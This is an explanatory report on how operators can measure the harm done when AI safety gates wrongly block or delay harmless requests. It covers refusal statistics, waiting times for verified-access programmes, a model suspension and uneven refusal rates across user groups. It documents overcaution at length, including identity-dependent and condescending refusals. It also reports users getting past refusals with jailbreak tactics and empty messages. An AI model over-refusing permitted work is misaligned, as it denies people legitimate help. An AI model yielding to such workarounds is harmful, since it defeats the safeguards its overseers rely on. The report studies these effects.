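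Silent trials are good at finding mistakes before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a test of an automatic checker for a working AI agent, including a rule that treated repeated boilerplate text as a sign of fabrication. On the first day, the rule fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared, and it would have done so every day. The developers fixed it that day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without firing. Those 26 days suggest that false alarms are rare, but they provide no live evidence that the checker can catch real problems.

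A silent trial measures only part of what a block changes, and which part depends on whether the new gate is stricter or looser than the old one. If it is stricter, the requests it would newly block are still passing, so the operator can measure how many of those people finish their task (the 80%). This is the easy half of D'Amour's lending problem. The operator can't measure how many would still finish if blocked (the 62%). If the new gate is looser, the old one is still blocking the requests that the new one would allow, so the operator can measure only the 62%.

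Hospitals have used silent trials to test AI for some time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of studies on deployed medical AI, cites Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), who found that researchers described and reported these trials in very different ways and had no formal guidance to follow. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a step before a randomised trial, because a medical tool should be judged by whether patients do better.

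### A natural experiment in old conversations

Models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. *RAW* ("refusal aversion in the wild"; Kireyev, 2026) used this randomness to estimate how refusals affect whether people keep talking to a model. Public collections of old conversations already contained both outcomes, so the study needed no experiment.

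1. Kireyev took 354,127 conversations with 15 models from two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.
2. A language model labelled each first reply as a refusal or not, with a second model as a backup. The two agreed on 89% of the replies that both labelled.
3. The analysis kept only conversations whose opening prompt had at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool, because refusals are concentrated there.
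4. Software turned each prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and Kireyev added the risk score. Prompts with similar numbers ask for similar things.
5. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the first reply.
6. Kireyev then compared refused prompts with very similar ones that the same model had answered.

The quantity to estimate is the average effect of a refusal on the conversations in which one happened:

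effect = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1 ]

Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 otherwise, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. The average, E, covers only conversations in which the model refused (T = 1). The formula is therefore the share of refused users who continued minus the share of the same users who would have continued if the model had answered.

Nobody could observe whether refused users would have continued if they had received an answer, so a statistical model predicted this from the answered conversations. A second model estimated how likely each prompt was to be refused. Kireyev used these estimates to correct the predictions, giving more weight to answered prompts that closely resembled refused ones. One prompt, which appeared ten times with identical wording, asked for an episode of a series based on the Disney film *Encanto* in which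 a character hypnotises her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused it nine times and answered it once. For one refused user who left, the model estimated a 29% chance that they would have continued after an answer.

Kireyev analysed each model separately on each set of conversations. This gave 19 comparisons, of which 13 had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. Seven of these showed a statistically significant loss.

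| Model and conversations | Change in share who continued, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), higher-risk WildChat | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), higher-risk WildChat | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), higher-risk WildChat | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general WildChat | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
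| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, higher-risk WildChat | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

The other six showed no clear effect. For one of them, the open model Koala-13b, users whom it refused were 21 points less likely to continue than users whom it answered. After adjustment the gap was about 3 points, and its interval included zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so the raw comparison overstates the effect of refusal. The adjustment made much less difference for the older GPT-4 versions, so there is no standard correction for a raw gap.

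GPT-4o appears twice in the table, with the same model version but quite different losses. The loss from a refusal therefore depends on who is asking as well as on the model, so an operator would have to run the analysis on its own logs. Kireyev puts the labelling cost at about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

The method relies on the prompt's meaning and risk score capturing everything that affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue, but they might miss a factor such as writing style or a jailbreak trick. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 comparisons, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to make the result non-significant. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, and both collections came from free research or demonstration sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the exact losses probably don't carry over to the models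 and customers of late 2026. Some of the refused prompts were jailbreaks or otherwise harmful, so the figures describe refusals in general, not only wrongful ones.

Strict gates are the hardest to study this way. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers to include it in the main set of 13 models. A separate classifier with a fixed threshold may block an identical prompt every time, leaving almost no answers to compare with refusals. Comparing requests just above and below the threshold would be more useful in that case.

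The largest problem with using re-engagement to measure harm is that users who come back have not necessarily been helped. Another language model sorted the non-empty messages that users sent after a refusal. Of these, 58% repeated or reworded the request and a further 20% tried to get around the refusal with jailbreak tactics, so most of the people who "re-engaged" were still trying to get their first question answered. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo comparison, refusals seemed to increase the chance of another message, though the interval included zero. In that group, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, and sending an empty message often made the model produce what it had just refused.

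Users may also leave because they got what they needed. This study would record that the pharmacist continued if they spent ten minutes rewording a refused question, but not if they got the right dose in one reply and stopped there. A 10-point drop in re-engagement therefore can't be converted into a number of unfinished tasks, and it could overestimate or underestimate the harm.

### Asking people afterwards

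Sometimes the only way to find out whether someone finished a task is to ask them. A follow-up survey should go to people whose requests were blocked and to comparable people who got an answer, with the same questions and the same delay for both groups. Questions about what they did next and what they ended up with should come before questions about how they felt.

People who gave up are less likely to reply, which distorts the result even when both groups get the same survey. Suppose 40% of the people who finished their task reply, but only 20% of those who didn't. In the invented example, 88.9% of respondents in the passed group and 76.5% in the blocked group would then report finishing. The gap would shrink from 18 points to 12.4, and the estimate of lost tasks would fall from 3,600 to about 2,500. Paying a small random sample of non-responders to answer a shorter survey would show how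 large the distortion is.

Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for these questions. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 replies from an AI system that never refused, sometimes refused or often refused. Some of the answers were correct and others were deliberately wrong. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong ones, and least satisfied with refusals, although they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. A gate that replaced refusals with confident mistakes could therefore raise its satisfaction scores while leaving its users worse off.

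Nahar and colleagues found that explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Occasional refusals also didn't lead participants to regard the system's other answers as more accurate. The study covered refusals for lack of information, with reasons such as conflicting sources, so people may react differently when a model implies that their question is dangerous. Participants were also rating replies to questions the researchers had chosen, so the refusals didn't disrupt any task of their own.

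*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied refusals of potentially harmful requests by having 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motive made almost no difference to how people saw the reply. These findings are useful for wording refusals, but a reply that people like may not help them. A friendly explanation of how antidotes work could score well and still leave a pharmacist without the dose they needed, as a flat refusal would.

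Kireyev also describes a study by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the comparisons they appeared in, compared with 36% for other replies. Some of that gap could come from the prompts, as with Koala-13b, and a vote records which reply someone preferred but not what they did afterwards. Interviews, such as those with people who sought mental health support, can show some of what happened to individuals after a refusal, but they can't provide an average.

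### When passing the request would be too dangerous

Random passes and a staggered loosening of the threshold are unsafe for requests that could contribute to mass harm. They are also unethical, because the people who might suffer never agreed to take part. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that malicious users could exploit a randomised moderation experiment. If an AI gate gives 5% of accounts a pass at random, someone who opens 50 accounts has a 92% chance of getting at least one.

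An operator can still learn something about these blocks from silent trials and comparisons around the existing threshold, which release nothing that the gate wasn't already releasing. If an access programme for vetted professionals has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, the operator can admit them in random order and compare the work of those admitted with that of people still waiting. Researchers can also set tasks that use a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one, and randomly give some biologists the blocked version of the assistant. The results of these two experiments apply to people willing to go through vetting or join a study.

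For real requests that remain blocked, the operator can produce the withheld answer inside a closed system and show it only to experts already cleared to see such material. The experts compare it with what the person received and judge whether the withheld answer would have changed the outcome. They may overrate a good answer because they can't know whether the person would have understood or used it. Testing their judgement on low-risk requests with known outcomes would help.

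Where even this isn't possible, the operator should publish a range. Suppose 2,000 of the invented assistant's 20,000 wrongful blocks are too risky to study, and a trial finds that blocking lowers the completion rate by 18 percentage points for the other 18,000. Those 18,000 blocks prevented 3,240 tasks from being finished. If 62% of the people behind the remaining 2,000 requests finish despite the block, and blocks never help anyone finish, then those blocks prevented between 0 and 760 more, for a total of 3,240 to 4,000. The uncertain tasks are fairly few, but they could include the vaccine researchers' projects, and one of those may matter more than hundreds of the other tasks.

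## Measuring the cost of delay

Of the 20,000 people the invented assistant's gate wrongly blocks each month, 12,400 still finish their task. A count of lost tasks leaves out any harm to them, even if some got their answer a week after they needed it. To include that harm, the operator has to measure how long these people waited and how much the delay hurt them.

### When the clock starts and stops

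A measure of delay should cover the time from when someone first needs help until they have help they can use. Operators tend to measure a shorter period, such as the days between an application for looser access and the decision, because both dates are in their own records. Suppose a gate blocks a security engineer. The engineer may need a day to learn that an exemption exists and two more to get a manager to apply for it. If the decision then takes two days, and an administrator still has to switch the access on, the operator would record a two-day wait, but the engineer would have waited about a week.

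A single typical figure, such as the median, can fail to reflect most of the waiting. Suppose that 100 people apply for access, of whom 60 wait one day, 25 wait four days, ten wait 14 days and five wait 60 days. The median wait is one day, but the average is six, and the five slowest cases account for half of all the days waited. An operator should publish the median, the 90th percentile (14 days here) and the average, because the total days waited can't be calculated from the median.

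People who give up make these figures look better. If the five slowest applicants give up and the operator averages only completed applications, the average falls from 6 days to 3.2, although nobody got help any sooner. Leaving out people who are still waiting has a similar effect, because long waits are the least likely to have ended. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they usually handle it with the Kaplan–Meier method:

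share still waiting after day t = product, over each day up to t, of (1 − people helped that day / people still waiting as that day began)

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants get access on the first day, which leaves 40. Ten of those applied only yesterday, so their second-day results aren't known yet and they drop out of the calculation. If 15 of the other 30 get access on the second day, the share still waiting after two days is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20%. The method assumes that people who drop out of the calculation would have gotten access at about the same rate as the rest. That is reasonable for recent applicants but wrong for people who gave up, so a study should report giving up as a separate outcome.

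Measuring how long applicants wait for an exemption misses the people who never apply. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer read the requirements for an exemption, objected to waiting several business days and handing over an ID, and used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm and fix the flaw. To estimate how many others never apply, an operator could take a random sample of accounts that met a block an exemption would have removed, and check how many of them applied within a month.

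### Turning waits into a total

The basic formula multiplies the number of people by the length of the wait and by what they lose in each hour of it:

cost of delay = people waiting × length of wait × (benefit per hour with the help − benefit per hour with the substitute)

Suppose the block delays each of the 12,400 late finishers by three hours, for a total of 37,200 hours. If a substitute gives them half the benefit in the meantime, the loss is equivalent to 18,600 hours with no help at all. Both figures count elapsed time, and people can do other things while they wait. If each person spends only 20 minutes on extra work, such as rewording the question, that totals about 4,100 hours. Researchers should report which of these three quantities they measured, because the largest is about nine times the smallest.

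The same total can also come from very different months. If 124 people waited 250 hours each and everyone else waited half an hour, the total would still be about 37,000 hours. Most users would hardly have noticed the delay, but those 124 would have lost about ten days each.

Multiplying the length of a delay by a fixed benefit per hour is often wrong, because some hours of waiting do more harm than others. For the pharmacist, the first hour may do nearly all of the harm, while a vaccine researcher may lose almost nothing until a grant deadline passes in the fifth week. In such cases it is better to estimate the loss for several lengths of wait, multiply each loss by the number of people who waited that long, and add up the results.

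Applications for looser access form a queue, and for a steady queue there is a simple rule, called Little's law:

people waiting = applications per day × average wait in days

If the invented assistant's operator gets 300 applications a day and takes five days to process each, 1,500 people are waiting at any time. If access would save each of them an hour a day over what they use in the meantime, they lose 1,500 hours a day between them. Cutting the wait to two days would leave 600 people waiting and save 900 of those hours. The rule stops working when applications arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. With 300 arriving and 250 reviewed each day, a queue that starts empty holds 1,500 people after 30 days, and a new applicant then waits six days. The wait keeps growing until the operator hires more reviewers or people stop applying, and the operator could easily mistake a drop in applications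 for an improvement.

### Verified access as a gate

Anthropic and OpenAI both let security professionals and life scientists apply for looser safeguards. These programmes shorten the wait for people who would otherwise stay blocked indefinitely. But they are also gates, and can wrongly refuse people or admit them slowly.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in the version updated on October 6, 2026, has three tiers.

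| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | None |

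Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations need a business registration number and must attest to security controls, such as replacing, at least every seven days, the keys their software uses to reach Claude. Red Team Access requires much more, including background checks and evidence of offensive work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers, so a skilled tester working alone can't qualify. People on the free plan can't use the programme. Companies that want to let their own customers prompt the model can't apply either, because Anthropic has not opened that category.

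The targets cover only part of the wait. On most business products, an administrator has to assign the access after approval, and customers who reach Mythos models through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days. Someone wrongly refused Defense Access and approved on the second try would wait about 11 days, even if Anthropic met its target both times. For Red Team Access, the wait would be about five weeks. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it during the review, so the delay does less harm to work that the lower tier covers.

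Some people wait much less. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whom Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But one case can't show how common such short waits are, and people who were approved quickly may be more likely to write favourably about the programme.

Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". OpenAI's equivalent considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. OpenAI tells scientists to request an application from their account representative, so a small laboratory without a representative may struggle to get one.

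OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, was formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check, stronger account security and a physical security key. The company rejects anyone the check identifies as under 18, and the programme isn't available in every region. Defenders in excluded regions can't apply, so data on waiting times doesn't capture their exclusion.

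Wrongful refusals happen in both programmes. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its page that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". OpenAI removed some Daybreak users' access because of a fault in its verification process, apologised, and asked them to reapply without guaranteeing they would get back in. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports passing the ID check and still getting a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Anthropic had verified the researcher instantly, and OpenAI had approved a colleague after a few tries on different devices. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not support retries or appeals. OpenAI's current guide allows another attempt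 if the verification page offers one. The researcher probably qualified, given Anthropic's decision and the colleague's approval, but the two companies may have different rules.

Neither company appears to have published how many people apply to these programmes, how many it approves or refuses, or how long decisions actually take. OpenAI doesn't appear to state a target decision time for Daybreak either. A useful release would give, for each tier, the number of applicants approved, refused, still waiting and withdrawn, along with the median and 90th percentile wait. It would also include how many refused applicants were later approved on the same evidence, since their first refusals were probably mistakes. Both companies must already hold most of these numbers.

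### Nineteen days without Fable 5

When a whole model is withheld, the delay begins for all of its users at once. According to an Anthropic notice quoted in Willison (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, suspended both on June 12 to comply with US export controls, and restored access on July 1, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds this to two weeks, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* rounds it to three.

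Tom's Hardware reports that the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff who were not US citizens, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. A count of the people the order was meant to exclude would therefore miss many of those who lost access. Some users also waited longer than others to regain access. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Fable 5 came back, Mythos 5 was available only to selected US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

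A hold can stop far more harmless requests than a strict gate. If the invented assistant went offline for 19 days of a 30-day month, about 633,000 harmless requests would go unanswered, roughly as many as its gate wrongly blocks in 32 months. But each unanswered request might do less harm than an ordinary wrongful block, because people know at once that they need an alternative.

Fable 5's users also still had a good substitute in Claude Opus 4.8, which many of them had presumably used the week before. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it. The loss was therefore only the difference between the two models over 19 days.

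To price those 19 days, a researcher would need several kinds of data that Anthropic and its customers hold:

- the number of people who would have used each model on each day, and for what kinds of work;
- how much better or faster they did that work with Fable 5 than with the substitute they chose;
- how much of the work they postponed and then caught up on in July, and how much they never did;
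- the time they spent moving projects to another model and back.

An estimate based only on July usage would be too high if people were catching up on postponed work, and could be too low if some customers had left for good in June.

### Thirty days before release

The executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a different kind of hold. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Just Security. The Center for American Progress argues that, after the June withdrawal, the framework is voluntary "in name only" because developers have seen what the government can do to a model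 it objects to.

The review is limited to 30 days, but the delay it causes could be anything from zero to 30 days or more. The review causes no delay if the developer hands over a model whose own tests will take another month anyway, but all of it counts as delay if the model was ready to ship. Measuring the delay requires three dates for each model: when the government got access, when the developer released it, and when the developer would have released it without the review. The third date can't be observed, and developers have a reason to claim it was early. Internal release plans written before the review began would be better evidence than anything developers say afterwards.

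If reviews push back every release by 30 days, users stay 30 days behind where they would otherwise be, but they don't fall further behind with each release. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1. At that pace, a constant 30-day delay would leave users one version behind about 43% of the time. During that time they would lose the improvement from one version to the next, which is probably much less than they would lose by having no model at all. The delays would add up if they also slowed research on the next model, for example because the developer learned less from users.

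### What a delay can buy

Defenders of holds reply that developers can use the time to find and fix faults before anyone exploits them. The June withdrawal offers some support for this. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. By the time the model returned, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

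But Anthropic could perhaps have trained the same classifier while Fable 5 stayed online. If so, the hold's only benefit was the harm it prevented in the meantime, which depends on how many people would have used the technique and what they could have done with it. Anthropic says that Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, offers attackers no unique abilities, and that US government testers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, 19 more days of the old safeguards would probably have done little damage. However, Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and had already called the order a possible "misunderstanding" in a statement carried by *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). After the hold ended, the new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one.

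A developer can also avoid a hold by excluding some users. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions so that it could launch Fable 5 weeks or months sooner, by its own estimate. Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, 50,000 of whom want it for biology, and good biology safeguards take 60 days to build. A hold would create 60 million user-days of waiting. Launching without biology would reduce that to 3 million, and the biologists would wait no longer than under a hold, so the launch is clearly better in this example.

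The argument weakens if the exclusion lasts longer than the hold would have. During a hold, the developer loses income from every user and has a strong incentive to finish the safeguards. Once 95% of users have the model, much of that incentive is gone. If the 50,000 biologists in the example end up waiting 200 days, the total delay is 10 million user-days, still far below the hold's 60 million, but each biologist has waited 140 days longer than under the hold. Fable 5's safeguards still blocked professional biology after the August revision, 59 days after launch, so the exclusion may well have outlasted the hold. Nobody outside the company can be certain, because "weeks or months" is too vague for a comparison.

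### What drug approval shows about pricing a wait

Economists have argued for more than fifty years about the harm done by delaying new medicines, and people in AI policy now compare AI regulation to drug approval. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines.

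A 1962 US law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law. Fewer than half that many did. He used sales data to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to buyers, then subtracted what buyers saved by wasting less money on drugs that didn't work. The savings were small, and he concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

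Critics questioned the prediction behind these estimates, because the number of new drugs had started to fall before the law passed and fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which leaves a factor of about two to attribute to US regulation. Peltzman's values are also open to doubt because they depend on what people paid for drugs, and neither doctors nor patients always know whether a drug works.

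While Peltzman mostly measured drugs that never appeared, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell studied drugs that arrived late, a delay that became known as the drug lag. In a 1973 comparison covering the decade after the law, he found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. He later estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. The delay had protected Americans from a danger that nobody knew about when critics first estimated the harm done by the delay. That doesn't show the delay was worthwhile, because related drugs had similar benefits without this side effect, and some of them also reached American patients late.

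Later studies tried to measure the benefits and harms of faster drug review in the same unit. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Using worst-case assumptions about drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, they estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost. In the same year, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, a deadline can do harm that an average over all faster reviews would hide, which matters for a government review of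 AI models that must finish within 30 days.

The drug researchers had a large advantage because Britain and the United States approved the same drugs at different times. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 everywhere at once, so there is no comparison country, but access returned in stages. Customers who used Anthropic's own apps got the model back on July 1, and those who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. A researcher with access to both groups' records could compare how much work they finished while only the first group had the model. The two groups are different kinds of customers, so the comparison would have to account for how much each finished in late June, when neither had it.

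## Checking which groups are blocked most

The invented assistant's gate wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests overall, but it may treat some people much worse than others. Suppose people writing in a second language send 5% of the harmless requests, or about 50,000 a month. The gate blocks 8% of theirs and about 1.7% of everyone else's:

overall rate = 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1.68% = 2%

The second-language writers send 5% of the requests but receive about 4,000 of the 19,996 wrongful blocks, or 20%. The overall rate can also improve without helping them. If the operator halves the rate for everyone else, the overall rate falls to 1.2%, and the operator can report a 40% cut in wrongful blocks. The gate still blocks 8% of second-language requests, and those blocks now make up a third of all wrongful blocks.

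To find such gaps, an operator needs a subgroup review, which measures blocks and their costs separately for different groups of people.

### Choosing the groups

The operator should choose which groups to check by considering how the gate might wrongly block their requests. The easiest groups to look up, such as free and paying customers, may not be the ones most affected.

| Group | How the gate could fail them |
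|---|---|
| People writing in a second or less common language | The classifier learned mostly from fluent English |
| Dialect speakers | Ordinary grammar or slang resembles abusive text in the training data |
| Disabled people | They may be unable to take a live selfie, or may often ask about strong medicines |
| Some professions | Toxicologists and cyber defenders need words that the gate treats as warnings |
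| People in some countries | A verified-access programme may not operate there |
| People without identity papers | They can't pass an identity check |

Sex educators are another profession worth checking, especially for a health assistant. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Dodge and colleagues that word blocklists suppress harmless text by sex educators and queer people.

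Block rates don't count the people in the last two rows who never get access, so the operator would have to reach them through surveys or outside organisations and ask what they had wanted to do.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Telling a 2% block rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 harmless requests from each group. With that many, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are really equal. For block rates p₁ and p₂, the formula is:

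requests per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The gap between 1.7% and 8% is much wider, and about 180 requests per group would usually reveal it.

Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. In 20 independent comparisons of groups that the gate treats equally, each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the level for each falls to 0.25%, which raises the requests needed per group from 1,140 to about 2,170. The operator should also write down its comparisons before it looks at the data. An analyst who tries a hundred groupings and reports only the most striking one still has to correct for all hundred.

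Ranking the groups and comparing the best with the worst exaggerates the gap further. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten language groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. The average gap between the best and worst group was 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases each, and still 4.6 with 400. By the same reasoning, ten groups with a true block rate of 2% and 1,140 requests each would show a gap of about 1.3 points, such as 1.4% against 2.7%. Bootstrap intervals, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, didn't solve the problem. They never included a true gap of zero, and they included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

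Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead:

1. Calculate the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest block rates.
2. Shuffle the outcomes (blocked or passed) among all the requests at random, keeping the size of each group the same, and calculate the gap again.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few thousand times. The average of these gaps is the gap to expect from chance alone.
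4. Count how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation.

If a few people send most of a group's requests, the analyst should shuffle whole accounts, because requests from one account aren't independent. The operator should also publish each group's rate, its number of requests and a Wilson interval.

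Some groups will be too small for a clear answer. If a group sends 200 harmless requests and the gate blocks eight, its rate is 4%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 7.7%. If the rate for everyone else is 2%, the gate may block this group equally often or nearly four times as often. The operator should report the result as "undetermined", because readers could take "no significant difference" to mean that the gate treats the group equally. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) warn in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the common habit of dropping small groups from the analysis can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Collecting several months of requests would help if the gate hasn't changed over that time. Otherwise the operator can write extra test requests for that group.

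Combining traits quickly makes groups small. Six yes-or-no traits produce 64 combinations, which would need about 73,000 requests at 1,140 per combination, and some combinations may describe only one user. It is more practical to choose a few combinations in advance, such as nurses who write in a second language, and give a reason for each.

### When nobody knows who belongs to a group

Most operators don't know whether a user is disabled or has identity papers. They can still test whether the gate blocks some languages or dialects more than others by sending it the same harmless requests in each. Sabadin and colleagues want native speakers to write or check these requests, because translated text doesn't match how people speak. Operators can run this test without personal data, but it can't show how the gate affects real users.

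Software can guess some traits from the text, but its mistakes make the gap in block rates look smaller. Suppose it recognises 80% of the second-language requests and wrongly labels 5% of the others as second-language. More than half of the requests labelled second-language would then come from other people. The measured block rates would be 4.6% for the labelled group and 1.8% for the rest, a gap of 2.8 points instead of the actual 6.3.

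The operator can also ask a random sample of users which groups they belong to, but those with the most to fear from answering are the least likely to do so. A list of users who lack identity papers could do more harm than the blocks if it leaked or a government demanded it. For traits like this, an outside organisation could collect the answers and give the operator only group totals. The answers also have to stay out of anything the model reads, because a user's stated identity can change how often a model refuses.

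Researchers can also recruit volunteers. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had ChatGPT users paste 13 set questions into their own accounts, where the model could draw on what it had stored about them. Participants could choose whether to share those stored memories with the researchers. A similar study could ask volunteers about their language, profession or disability and compare refusals across these groups, although volunteers may not be typical users.

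### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Most published studies use invented users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short first-person biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. They tested three models from 2024 and counted any reply that didn't choose an answer as a refusal.

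| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude refused less educated foreign users, whom the biographies mostly presented as non-native speakers, about three times as often as anyone else. Neither being less educated nor being foreign had much effect alone. If all four kinds of user were equally common, a reviewer who checked only education would have found refusal rates of about 7% for less educated users and 3.5% for highly educated users, and would have wrongly concluded that Claude also refused less educated Americans more often.

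*Study*, MIT News' summary of the research, says that "the models" refused less educated foreign users at higher rates. The table supports this only for Claude, since the other two models refused them slightly less often than users with no biography. The loss of accuracy was more widespread, and counting refusals doesn't measure it. Claude's score on the science questions fell from 95.6% to 69.3% for a less educated user from Iran.

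Many of Claude's refusals to less educated users expressed concern about misleading them rather than about danger. Claude said it didn't want to guess, yet it answered the same questions correctly for other users. The researchers also found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of refusals to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated users.

These users may have been caricatures, because the researchers had GPT-4 write many of the biographies from prompts such as "very uneducated" and "speaks poor English". They acknowledge that models tend to exaggerate when they imitate people, but they saw no systematic difference with biographies adapted from real ones. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information about them.

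In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether stating an identity has the same effect as writing in a dialect. They gave two open-weight models unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. Some prompts began with a profile, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no profile but gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English (Singlish) or standard English. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. The other model, Gemma-3-12B, gave these results on 2,201 prompts per row.

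| Profile or wording | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black profile | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| White profile | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Singaporean profile | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| African American English, no profile | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
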